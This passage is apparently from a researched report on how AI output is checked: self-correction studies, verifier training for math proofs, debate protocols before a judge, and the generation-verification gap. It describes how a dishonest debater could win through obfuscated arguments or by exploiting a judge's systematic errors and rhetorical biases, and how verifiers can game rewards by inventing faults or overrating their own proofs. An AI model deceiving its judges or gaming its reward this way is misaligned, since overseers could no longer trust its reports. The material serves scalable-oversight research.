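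On this view, an outside checker compensates for a weakness in the current model that the next model may not have, as Rajasekaran found on easier tasks. But this argument also holds only if a model can judge its own work, and the evidence from 2023 suggested that it couldn't.

### Asking for a second look

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, ask why a model that can correct its answer wouldn't give the right one to begin with. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 answer a question, review the answer for problems and answer again, for up to two rounds, with no outside feedback on whether the answers were correct.

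After two rounds of self-review, every model was less accurate than at the start on every benchmark tested. GPT-4's accuracy on a sample of 200 grade-school maths problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89% after the second. On multiple-choice questions about common sense, GPT-3.5 dropped from 75.8% to 38.1% after a single review. The wrong options in those questions often look relevant, and the researchers think the request for a review pushed the model towards switching to another option.

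On the maths problems, GPT-3.5 kept its answer about three quarters of the time. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to spoil a right one than to fix a wrong one. Earlier studies had reported gains from self-correction because they used the answer key to decide when to stop. With the key, GPT-3.5 improved from 75.9% to 84.3%, but the key showed which answers to leave alone, and working that out is the hardest part of self-correction.

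The study also found little support for separate reviewers. When three copies of GPT-3.5 discussed each other's answers for two rounds, they scored 83.0% on the maths problems using nine responses. A majority vote among nine independent answers scored 88.2%. On a constrained writing task where others had found that self-correction helped, Huang and colleagues put fuller instructions in the first prompt. The model then scored 81.8 on its first attempt and 75.1 after correcting itself, so in this case improving the model's instructions worked better than adding a check.

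All these models were prompted to check their own answers, with no special training in doing so. The results show that being able to answer questions didn't make the models able to check their answers, but they don't rule out that a model could learn to.

### Training a model to mark its own proofs

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried to teach this skill for mathematical proofs. Developers had made models very good at competitions that ask only for a final answer by rewarding correct answers. But bad reasoning can lead to a correct answer, and models trained this way still wrote invalid proofs and often accepted them as valid. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a process that trains the checker first.

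The researchers collected 17,503 competition problems and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of these, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to one with sound logic but minor errors or gaps, and 0 to one with a fatal flaw. The researchers then trained a verifier to list a proof's faults and score it. Its reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its score and the mathematicians' score.

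A verifier could earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right score while citing faults that didn't exist. The experts therefore scored the verifier's reports as well, and the researchers used those scores to train a "meta-verifier", which checks whether the reported faults are real and whether they justify the score. The researchers multiplied the first verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so inventing a fault now lowered the reward even when the proof's score was right. The average quality of the first verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. But the researchers measured that quality with the same meta-verifier they had used to set the reward.

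The maker came next, starting from the verifier's weights. The simplest reward for it would be the verifier's score for each proof. Shao and colleagues found, however, that a maker asked to write a proof and assess it in the same answer tended to call it correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. It could fix faults that the verifier pointed out, but it didn't judge its own work as strictly. They therefore rewarded the maker for assessing its proof accurately as well:

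reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of the maker's own score × quality of its self-assessment

The verifier supplies the proof score and judges the quality of the self-assessment. Accuracy is again 1 minus the distance between the two scores, and an answer in the wrong format earns nothing. If the quality is perfect, the rewards work out as follows:

| Verifier's score for the proof | Maker's score for the proof | Reward |
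|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A failed proof can score 0.24 if the model marks it as failed, but scores 0 if the model declares it correct. A successful proof scores much higher than an admitted failure, so the model does best by finding and fixing faults before it answers.

But the formula doesn't require the maker to be sure. Suppose a proof has a 60% chance of being correct and a 40% chance of being worthless. Declaring it correct earns an average reward of 0.60, while declaring it worthless earns about 0.55. The reward therefore favours claiming success whenever success is more likely than not, which is a low standard for a proof.

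As the maker improved, its errors became harder to spot in a single reading, so the researchers had the verifier read each new proof many times and used meta-verification to check any faults it reported. If no reading turned up a confirmed fault, the proof was labelled correct. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced the human experts, and in quality checks the labels agreed well with expert judgement. But a fault that every reading missed would still enter the training data in a proof labelled correct, and the maker might learn to repeat it.

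### One model in both roles

For the hardest problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs and checked each of them 64 times. It then rewrote the best ones using the faults it had reported, stopping when a proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. Human experts marked the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a gold-medal performance. On the 2024 Putnam, a North American competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, when the best human score was 90.

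The same model wrote and checked every proof in these tests, so a supporter of the single-model approach can argue that the separate verifier was a temporary aid that training made unnecessary. But the model judged its own proofs poorly until it was trained with feedback from a separate verifier, which had learned from experts' scores. The finished system also kept writing and checking partly separate. DeepSeek's checking prompt contains only the problem and the proof, so the model checked each proof in a fresh context.

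DeepSeek also tested the self-assessments that the model gives in the same answer as each proof. On 31 problems proposed for the 2024 IMO, the model revised its proofs up to seven times, stopping when it gave itself full marks. The proofs scored higher with more revisions, and those the model rated highest scored clearly above its average. However, these scores came from DeepSeek's own verifier, so they are weaker evidence than the experts' marks in the competitions.

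Other developers have since scored higher. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote scored 42 out of 42 at IMO 2026. Google DeepMind and OpenAI had each scored 35 the year before. According to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, a system from Huawei also got full marks, as did only seven of the 666 human contestants.

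Even with these scores, the best makers may still need checking. DataNorth's *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* (2026) reports that RedNote put a version of its model in a custom harness, which repeatedly generated proofs and used tools to evaluate and improve them. *MaxProof* (2026) describes a design by the Chinese company MiniMax that is closer to DeepSeek's. MiniMax trained a model to write proofs, check them and repair them in response to criticism, then merged these skills into one model that fills every role.

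NVIDIA's system scored 30 at IMO 2026, one point above the gold-medal threshold. For this system, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) largely copied DeepSeek's reward in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, but dropped the part for self-assessment, which had 0.24 of the weight. A gold-level system evidently doesn't need that part, although NVIDIA's might have done better with it.

The system used three versions of one model: the general release, a version trained to imitate worked examples and a version trained by reinforcement learning. On 30 practice problems worth 210 points, each version scored between 162 and 180 when it wrote and checked proofs alone. The full system, in which all three versions wrote proofs and the two specially trained ones checked them during the search, scored 188. The researchers didn't give every setup the same amount of computation, so combining versions may not account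 for the whole difference.

The three versions differed widely as checkers. Moshkov and colleagues had each version grade 300 proofs eight times and counted a proof as accepted only if it got full marks every time. The general release accepted 31.6% of the wrong proofs. The version trained on worked examples, more than half of them about checking proofs, accepted only 4.5%. Requiring the reinforcement-learning version to agree as well cut false acceptance to 1.1%, because that version rejected six of the eight wrong proofs the other had passed. Both training in checking and adding a second set of weights, even one derived from the same model, therefore seem to have helped.

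The stricter pair also rejected 81% of the correct proofs. NVIDIA could tolerate this because a rejected proof stayed in the pool for revision, and the system could still submit it if it found nothing better. In the competition, the checkers overrated the proofs for two problems; the official graders gave each one point out of seven.

A specialised checker can still outperform a leading general model at checking proofs. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a verifier built from a 35-billion-parameter model and trained, much like DeepSeek's, with a reward for the quality of its criticisms. The verifier checks each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes every check. On proofs it hadn't seen in training, it substantially outperformed GPT-5.5 at a high reasoning setting.

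### Learning to solve by learning to check

DeepSeek trained its model both to write proofs and to check them, which makes it hard to tell what each kind of training contributed. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the two separately. They trained one copy of each of three small Qwen2.5 models to solve maths problems, and another copy to judge whether its own solutions were right, with no reward for solving the problems.

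In both cases, a program decided what was correct by comparing the model's answers with reference answers. The researchers gave the self-checking copy equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so it couldn't do well by always giving the same verdict. They also tried alternating between the two kinds of training. The table gives the average accuracy of each version at solving problems from six maths benchmarks:

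| Model size (parameters) | Trained to solve | Trained only to self-check | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 22.7% |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 29.4% |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 40.3% |

The copies trained only to check solved problems about as well as those trained to solve them, and wrote much less. The largest used about 1,150 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer, compared with about 4,460 for its counterpart trained to solve problems. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to fewer of the empty self-checks that reasoning models often perform unprompted.

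Training a model to solve problems improved its checking less reliably than training it to check. Training the smallest model to solve problems raised its accuracy at judging another model's solutions only from 45.6% to 46.0%, while training it to check raised that accuracy to 62.3%. The researchers present this asymmetry as persistent, but it nearly disappears in the largest model, which reached 68.8% after learning to solve and 69.5% after learning to check. They tested no model larger than 7 billion parameters, so the asymmetry may matter much less for the models people now use for serious work.

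The averages also don't show that learning to check led to a lower score than learning to solve on one hard test. On problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the largest model scored 11.7% after learning to check and 18.1% after learning to solve. Alternating between the two raised the score to 17.7% but required extra computation during training. All the benchmarks were mathematical. The method can teach the maker to check, but as tested it needs a reference answer for every training problem, so the maker still depends on an outside source to determine which solutions are right.

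### Repairing the faulty step

In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can repair its reasoning from the point where it went wrong. In their method, the model writes its reasoning one complete step at a time. If a check finds that the answer is wrong, the model looks for the first faulty step, and the software deletes that step and everything after it. The model then continues from the last good step instead of starting again.

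The researchers tried this on eight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters, using problems in maths, science and common sense. They first used the answer key to tell the models which answers were wrong, and self-correction then raised accuracy by 15 to 31 percentage points. Dividing the reasoning into steps made it easier for models to find the error. A model was 2.7 times as likely to reach the right answer when it had gone back far enough to remove the first mistake. Three Claude models, not human experts, supplied the reference locations for those mistakes, and they didn't always agree.

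The gains were much smaller when the models had to identify the wrong answers themselves. They missed about a quarter of the wrong answers and flagged about a quarter of the right ones as wrong. Overall, they corrected 10.8% of the initially wrong answers and made 3.9% of the initially right ones wrong.

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how good the maker already is. A maker that starts with 60 right answers out of 100 would gain about 4 and lose about 2. At the same rates, one that starts with 90 would gain 1 and lose between 3 and 4. Gains and losses balance at an initial accuracy of about 73%. Better makers may well have better rates, but the same arithmetic helps explain why GPT-4 did worse when it reconsidered its maths answers in 2023. It was already right more than 95% of the time, so it had far more correct answers to spoil than errors to fix.

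Samanta and colleagues also gave the models their own explanations of what had gone wrong when they tried again. This nearly doubled the improvement for OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, which judged their own answers most reliably, but smaller models struggled to use the explanations. For models with at least 14 billion parameters, the full method matched or beat two earlier approaches that rewrite the whole answer. The researchers still identify self-checking as the bottleneck and recommend training models to do it.

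Having the model approach the answer from a different direction can also strengthen a self-check. *BiVerify* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this without any training. The model first works backward, testing whether its answer satisfies the conditions in the problem, and then works forward through the claims in its solution. If it changes the solution, both checks restart, and the system accepts an answer only when the same version passes both.

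On 170 competition problems, with seven model setups from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Google, this approach was on average 13.5 percentage points more accurate than the best earlier method in the comparison. It also did better than either direction alone. But mathematical software does the exact calculations, so the model isn't relying only on its own judgement.

Self-checks are less dependable where no calculation can confirm the answer. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) asked small models whether their own multiple-choice answers were correct. The study compared their verdicts with the length-adjusted probability that the model had given to its chosen answer, which takes less computation to obtain. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on difficult science questions, the probability ranked a right answer above a wrong one 56% of the time, barely better than chance,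 while the self-check did so 89% of the time.

On TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, the same model improved only from 59% to 67%, and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model fell from 61% to 49%. A model that has learned a misconception may apply it again when it checks the answer, though Phalod cautions that the two benchmarks don't cleanly separate misconceptions from slips in reasoning.

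## The case for debate before a judge

A model that has learned a misconception may apply it again when it checks its own answer, and a separate checker may share the misconception. People who favour debate try to address this by changing what the checker is rewarded for, which they think matters more than who the checker is. A judge who could never find an error alone may still recognise it once somebody points it out, so they would reward one player for exposing errors and the other for showing that a complaint is wrong. Two copies of the same model can take the two sides.

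*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example of debate in code review. One AI debater, the coder, writes a large pull request, and another, the critic, claims that a function in it returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coder defends the result by tracing the function step by step. The critic disputes one step, arguing that a software library called there doesn't behave as the coder claims. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the live service runs a different version. The judge then only has to check the version and doesn't need to understand the rest of the pull request.

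### The rules

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the protocol while working at OpenAI. Two AI players each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge then picks the winner. The judge's instructions might be "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, so each player benefits from exposing the other's false statements.

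The players choose what to argue and may give the same answer, so the rules don't force anyone to lie. In the paper's example, Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped listening after Alice's objection would have been misled, so the debate continues until one player has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. Alice can't switch to Hawaii halfway through, because a player who abandons an answer loses. Refuting one of the opponent's points is enough to win, which keeps the debate to a single line of argument.

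Irving and colleagues proposed debate mainly as a way to train models. The players practise against each other, as game-playing programs do, and the judge's verdicts provide the reward. If this works, the model learns to open with an answer that would hold up under challenge, and users can take that answer without running the debate. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show where this holds.

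Debate also lets the maker reply, which CriticGPT's reviews did not. A critic that invents a fault will lose if the maker can show that the fault isn't real. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepSeek's training with a meta-verifier as similar to debate.

### Consultancy and group discussion

Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer with no opponent. In some versions, the judge can ask the model questions. If judges do better after a debate than after a consultancy, the opponent has probably added something that a longer explanation would not.

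Comparing debate with consultancy can also make debate look better than it is. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out that consultancy is artificially weak when the model has to defend an answer it wouldn't endorse, so they use "open consultancy", in which the model argues for the answer it came up with.

Some researchers also use "debate" for multi-agent discussion, in which several models read each other's answers, revise their own and vote. No outside judge weighs the arguments, and no model is rewarded for proving another wrong. In Huang and colleagues' study, the three copies of GPT-3.5 that did worse than a simple majority vote were using this kind of discussion. The result is evidence against group discussion but has little bearing on debate before a judge.

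### Narrowing a dispute to one line

Suppose a judge must decide the total of 1,024 receipts but has time to check only a few sums and one receipt. Alice says the total is $51,300, but the true total is $51,200. She counted receipt 389 as $140 when it is for $40.

When Bob disputes the total, Alice has to give a subtotal for each half. She says $25,700 for receipts 1 to 512 and $25,600 for the rest, and the judge checks that these add up to $51,300. Bob has added up the receipts himself and knows that the first half comes to $25,600, so he challenges that half. Alice then has to split it into two quarters, and the extra $100 must appear in one of them or her figures won't add up. Each round halves the number of receipts in dispute. After ten rounds, only receipt 389 is left. The judge reads it, sees $40 and rules for Bob.

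The judge has done ten additions and read one receipt. For a million receipts, the debate would take 20 rounds. If Alice had told the truth, all her subtotals would have been right, and any challenge from Bob would have ended at a receipt that confirmed her figure.

Irving and colleagues apply the same halving to a much harder problem, counting the prime numbers below an enormous number. The judge still only has to add and subtract, then test whether one number is prime.

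### What the theory promises

To find out how far debate could extend a judge's reach in principle, Irving and colleagues turned to complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. They replaced the human judge with a program limited to polynomial time. This means that its work grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. The problems it can settle depend on how many moves the players make first:

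| What the judge receives | Problems it can settle |
|---|---|
| The question alone | P: those it can solve itself |
| A proposed solution | NP: those with solutions it can check |
| A proposal and a reply | Σ₂P: those where some proposal survives every possible reply |
| A debate whose length grows polynomially with the question | PSPACE: those solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes |

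With a proposal and a reply, the correct answer to a question *q* is yes when

there is an *x* such that, for every *y*, *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1

Here *x* is Alice's proposal, *y* is Bob's reply and *H* is the judge's verdict, where 1 means Alice wins. Every further move adds another "there is" or "for every". PSPACE includes problems far beyond the judge's ability, such as simulating a physical process for an exponential number of steps or playing a turn-limited version of Go perfectly.

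The result assumes that both players have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. It also assumes a precise question and a judge program that suits the problem and makes no mistakes. Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy and don't expect real systems to handle everything in PSPACE. Still, it shows that, in principle, a judge can settle questions much harder than those it could answer or check alone.

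### Errors that neither side can find

In the receipts example, Bob won because he could work out which half was wrong. In 2020, the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes described what happens when a player can't. The dishonest player breaks an easy question into parts that are too hard for anyone, at least one of which is false. Both players know there is an error somewhere, but neither can find it. Barnes called this the problem of obfuscated arguments, and it had come up in actual debates.

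Brown-Cohen and colleagues use prime numbers to show how a false claim can win a debate. In their example, a number is the product of two secret primes, each hundreds of digits long. A quick test shows both debaters, Alice and Bob, that the number isn't prime, but finding its factors would take far too long. Alice claims that it is prime anyway. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says that none contains a factor. Bob knows this is false for at least one range, but he can only guess which. He picks one, Alice splits it into ten smaller ranges, and so on. If only one range is false each time, Bob's chance of following the error through five rounds is 1 in 100,000. If he loses track of it, the judge ends up looking at a true statement and Alice wins.

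The judge could run the quick test too in this case, but most disputes have no such shortcut. The judge also cannot believe Bob merely because he says there is an error somewhere, since a dishonest Bob could say that about any long argument. Obfuscation therefore undermines debate's central claim, because refuting the lie takes far more work than telling it.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by making Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a human could check. Bob looks for a bad step, and the judge checks only the step in dispute. An honest player then needs only a polynomial amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgments stays the same however long the argument gets. The paper's example is a legal contract, in which a misplaced comma can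 cost millions. People would judge a small, fixed number of sentences instead of reading the whole document. The researchers also proved a version for judges whose answers vary at random, and checked the proof with Lean, a formal proof checker.

Alice couldn't use her ten ranges under these rules, because her full argument would have to cover every possible factor. But an honest model also couldn't win unless it could spell out its whole case. A coding model, for example, would have to document how and why every piece of its code works, in enough detail to answer any criticism in advance.

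### Giving odds instead of finding the error

In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, Bob no longer has to find the error. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into parts, and Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each part is true. Alice then has to choose a part whose probability she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues with that part until a human judges a small claim directly. The rewards grow each round, so an honest Alice who loses points early can more than recover them when Bob's probabilities are compared with the human's answer at the end.

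In the example with prime numbers, suppose again that only one range contains a factor. Bob is sure that Alice's overall claim is wrong, but he gives each range a 90% chance of containing no factor. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she will probably pick a range without one, where Bob's figure is only 10 percentage points too low. When she splits that range into ten, he gives each part a 99% chance, which is only 1 point too low, so she earns very little from an error she can't locate.

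This protection makes it harder for an honest Alice to win, because Bob can also assign low probabilities to the parts of a correct argument. She can count on winning only if she can answer every question the debate might reach and her argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if the following holds for every ε:

if each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε

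A low ρ means small doubts about the parts can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of these favorable studies would have to be wrong before the majority changed, so ρ is 4. A proof with 1,000 steps fails if any step is wrong, so its ρ is 1,000. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a formal proof checker could handle mathematical claims, leaving debate for claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence.

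If Alice has only an unstable argument, the protocol rejects her claim even if it is true. A dishonest Alice doesn't benefit from instability, because an honest Bob can still win on average over many questions, though this guarantee doesn't cover each individual question. Bob may also need much more computation than Alice. The paper's upper bound on his work includes a factor of 2 to the power of 3*q*, where *q* is the number of parts in each round. For ten parts, this factor is over a billion. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem that came from the original definition of stability.

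### How many human judgments a debate needs

Li and colleagues simplified the protocol and strengthened its guarantees in October 2026. Alice breaks her claim into parts and says which are true. If Bob then shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, she loses immediately. Otherwise, he picks one part at random for further debate, using odds calculated from the structure of the argument, and doesn't need to know which parts are false.

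For example, Alice says that a statistical assumption is justified because 66 of the 99 relevant papers support it, and both sides accept that a majority would be enough. If fewer than half of the papers actually support it, she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66, so Bob has more than a one-in-four chance of finding a false claim by checking one at random. The rules don't let Alice rely on a narrow margin, such as 50 of the 99 papers, because one false claim could then overturn the majority and Bob would have to check all 50.

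Suppose the argument has three levels, with 99 parts at each split and a ρ of 4. The full argument ends in nearly a million small claims. If Alice's answer is wrong, one debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing it, and about 190 debates would raise that chance to 95%. This guarantee holds for every question, and honesty is each player's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol that can learn about human judgment only by asking questions can do substantially better. Their count of questions includes the players' own predictions of what a human would answer.

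Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) report a much lower figure in *Debate is efficient with your time*. They count the bits the judge has to read, which is only about 20 for an input of a million bits. Alice writes out the whole computation, including the steps by which the judge would reach a verdict, and Bob points to one wrong step. Twenty bits are enough to identify one location among a million, and checking the step takes about three more. In the receipts example, Alice would list all her subtotals at once and Bob would give the number of a faulty line.

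The two results differ so much because the players in *Debate is efficient with your time* have unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows where the error is, while in Li and colleagues' protocol he may have to pick at random. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the low figure would hold for players with limited computing power. They also count only the bits a judge reads, which leaves out the effort of deciding a question that depends on human values.

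### Judges who make predictable mistakes

All these protocols eventually rely on a judge's answer. Repeating the debate can even out the judge's random mistakes, but systematic mistakes are more dangerous because a player can learn to exploit them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) as arguing that such mistakes can let the dishonest side win.

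Suppose the judge reads 1,023 of the receipts correctly but always misreads the remaining one. On a random sample of receipts, the judge would be about 99.9% accurate. But if Alice gives the correct total, a dishonest Bob can keep challenging whichever half contains that receipt. After ten rounds the judge misreads it and rules against her. Narrowing the dispute lets a judge with little time settle a large question, but it also lets a dishonest player choose which of the judge's answers decides it. A judge's average accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how safe the debate is.

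Irving and colleagues worried that a player might open with a falsehood the judge believes, and there is now some evidence that people's verdicts can be manipulated. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that rhetorical tricks such as jargon and padding moved the verdicts of 369 people by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was right. The researchers had kept only tricks that swayed at least one AI judge, so tricks in ordinary debates may have less effect. Training could make manipulation more common. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) expect players to learn to exploit the judge unless restrictions such as word limits prevent it.

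Voudouris and colleagues suggest that a jury with diverse members could help. If three judges each err 10% of the time, independently of one another, their majority verdict is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But judges who share a mistaken belief will all give the same wrong verdict, however many there are.

### A safety case built on debate

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute outline one in which training by debate helps to make an AI system honest. Elasky and colleagues describe the assumptions it depends on:

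- Debate gives a reward that developers can trust.
- Training converges, meaning that the players settle into strategies close to the best available.
- The players explore enough of the possible arguments. Training can't correct a dishonest strategy that a model never tries while it is being trained.
- Obfuscated arguments don't prevent honest players from winning.

*Can we trust the judge?*, a proposal for modelling human bias in debate, reports that Buhl and colleagues suggest training one player to attack while the other stays fixed, to encourage exploration. Irving (2025) says in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* that their sketch also identifies systematic human error as a weak point. Prover-estimator debate helps with obfuscated arguments when the prover can find a stable argument, but it still relies on the human's final answer being right.

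## When checking is easier than doing the work

Separate checkers, trained critics, self-checks and debate all rely on the assumption that work is easier to judge than to produce. If a model had to solve a problem itself before it could tell whether an answer was right, checking would take as much work as a second attempt and fail on the same hard problems. Researchers use the term "generation-verification gap" for how much better a model is at judging answers than at producing them.

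Sudoku should be much easier to check than to solve. In the small version, each row, column and block of a four-by-four grid must contain the numbers 1 to 4. Someone solving it may have to try several placements and abandon them. Checking a finished grid only requires looking at 12 groups of four numbers and confirming that the original clues are unchanged. As grids get bigger, the known ways of solving them become far slower, while checking stays quick.

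Checking a factual answer is different. If a model's answer dates a treaty to 1874, nothing in the answer shows whether the year is right. The checker must have already learned the correct year, and a model that had learned it would probably have given it in the first place.

### Where models show a gap

In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had models answer each question 128 times, judge every answer and keep those they rated highly. The gap they measure is essentially the verifier gain of a self-check. On 3,610 trivia questions, the largest Qwen2 model, with 72 billion parameters, was right 41% of the time. Filtering its answers raised this by less than one percentage point, and smaller models did not gain more.

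On four-by-four Sudoku, the same large model solved 9% of the puzzles, but 26% of the answers it kept after checking were right. The smaller Qwen2 models gained almost nothing from checking, so a task that is easy to check in principle can still be too hard for a particular model to check. Medium-sized models did benefit from checking their answers to school maths problems, even though the gap in difficulty between solving and checking looks narrower there. Song and colleagues suspect this is because training data contains many examples of people checking maths and few of people checking Sudoku.

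The gap also shrank when a model learned from its own filtered answers. On the maths problems, it almost disappeared after two or three rounds of training, whatever the model's size. A developer can therefore use self-checks to improve a maker, but the improvement soon stops without new information. The models tested were all older base models, trained only to predict text.

Facts are sometimes easier to check than the trivia result suggests. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models could recognise the right answer before they could supply it. After training on other facts, they became much worse at supplying the answer but could still recognise it.

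The same thing happens with real facts that models have only partly learned. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 was right half the time. When the researchers proposed a score, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. Models were no better at checking than at answering on subjects with very little coverage, where they could do neither, and the gap was smaller on well-covered subjects, where they did both well.

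The researchers made up the wrong scores in that test, whereas the wrong answers in Song and colleagues' study were the model's own. A model probably accepts its own mistakes more readily than someone else's. Davidson and colleagues also found that after a fact changed, the models gave the new answer when asked but accepted both the old and new answers as correct, so a checker like this could pass an outdated claim in a report.

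### GPT-4 with and without a sound checker

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2025) uses tasks for which a simple program can check any answer. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, the player colours the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour. Blocksworld requires a plan to rearrange stacked blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with the names of the actions and objects disguised.

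GPT-4 proposed an answer, and a separate prompt then asked it to check that answer. If it found a fault, it tried again with all its earlier attempts and criticisms in view, for up to 15 rounds. In other runs, a sound checker took over the checking and told GPT-4 what was wrong. The researchers also tried giving no feedback at all. GPT-4 simply received the original question again until the program accepted an answer or the attempts ran out. The table gives the share of 100 problems solved in each task:

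| Task | One attempt | GPT-4 checks itself | Program names the first error | Same question, up to 15 attempts | Same question, up to 25 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 28% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 40% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 68% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 9% | 14% |

Self-criticism helped only in Blocksworld. The program helped in every task, and most of the benefit remained when GPT-4 got no criticism and just kept guessing. The exception was again Blocksworld, where GPT-4 solved 60% of the problems when the program reported only that a plan was wrong, and 87% when it identified the first error.

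Checking a colouring only requires comparing the two colours at the ends of each connection. But GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings, often citing connections that weren't in the network. It accepted a smaller share of the correct colourings (about 4%) than of the wrong ones (6.5%), so its verifier gain was negative. In Mystery Blocksworld, it rejected 100 of 103 correct plans.

That version of GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models tend to err in the other direction. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-mini judged 1,000 competition proofs written in ordinary mathematical language. Reading each proof once, it accepted 92% of the correct ones but also about a third of the flawed ones. Strong and weak models accepted similar numbers of correct proofs but differed much more in how many errors they caught.

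The researchers therefore rejected a proof if any one of several checks found a fault. The model first read the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter. GPT-5-mini now caught 82% of the flawed proofs and still accepted 85% of the correct ones. A majority vote among repeated readings made almost no difference. If each reading independently has a 30% chance of noticing an error, there is a 92% chance that at least one of seven readings will notice it, but only a 13% chance that a majority will.

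Rejecting a proof on a single complaint works only if complaints are usually justified. The researchers looked at 20 proofs that GPT-5 had rejected and human graders had marked correct. Nine contained serious errors that the graders had missed, nine had minor ones, and only two of the complaints were baseless. For a much smaller Qwen model, 18 of 20 complaints were baseless.

### Programs first, opinions for the rest

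Stechly and colleagues conclude that language models should propose answers and that, wherever possible, sound external programs should decide which to accept. Programs can check only part of most real work, so in practice the check has to be split between a program and a model. In the brief on fast chargers that Nowicki and Bhat describe, a program could confirm that each cited page exists and contains the quoted words. Deciding whether the quotation supports the claim takes judgement, and a model's opinion is useful for that. If the model also has to look for the quotation, it can make a mistake that the program would not.

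Formal proof is the most extreme case. A mathematician or a model writes the proof as code in the language Lean, and a sound checker accepts or rejects it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude produced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof contains 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Nobody has to read all of it to trust the result, and it doesn't matter how many attempts failed first or how reliably Claude judges its own proofs.

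Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement matches what people meant. Suppose someone formalising a theorem about two numbers accidentally requires the first to be both larger and smaller than the second. No numbers meet that condition, so the theorem is trivially true and Lean will accept a one- or two-line proof. An author could also change what a symbol means somewhere in a large project. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2023), one member joked about announcing a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and asking people to ignore a definition hidden in 500 files of code.

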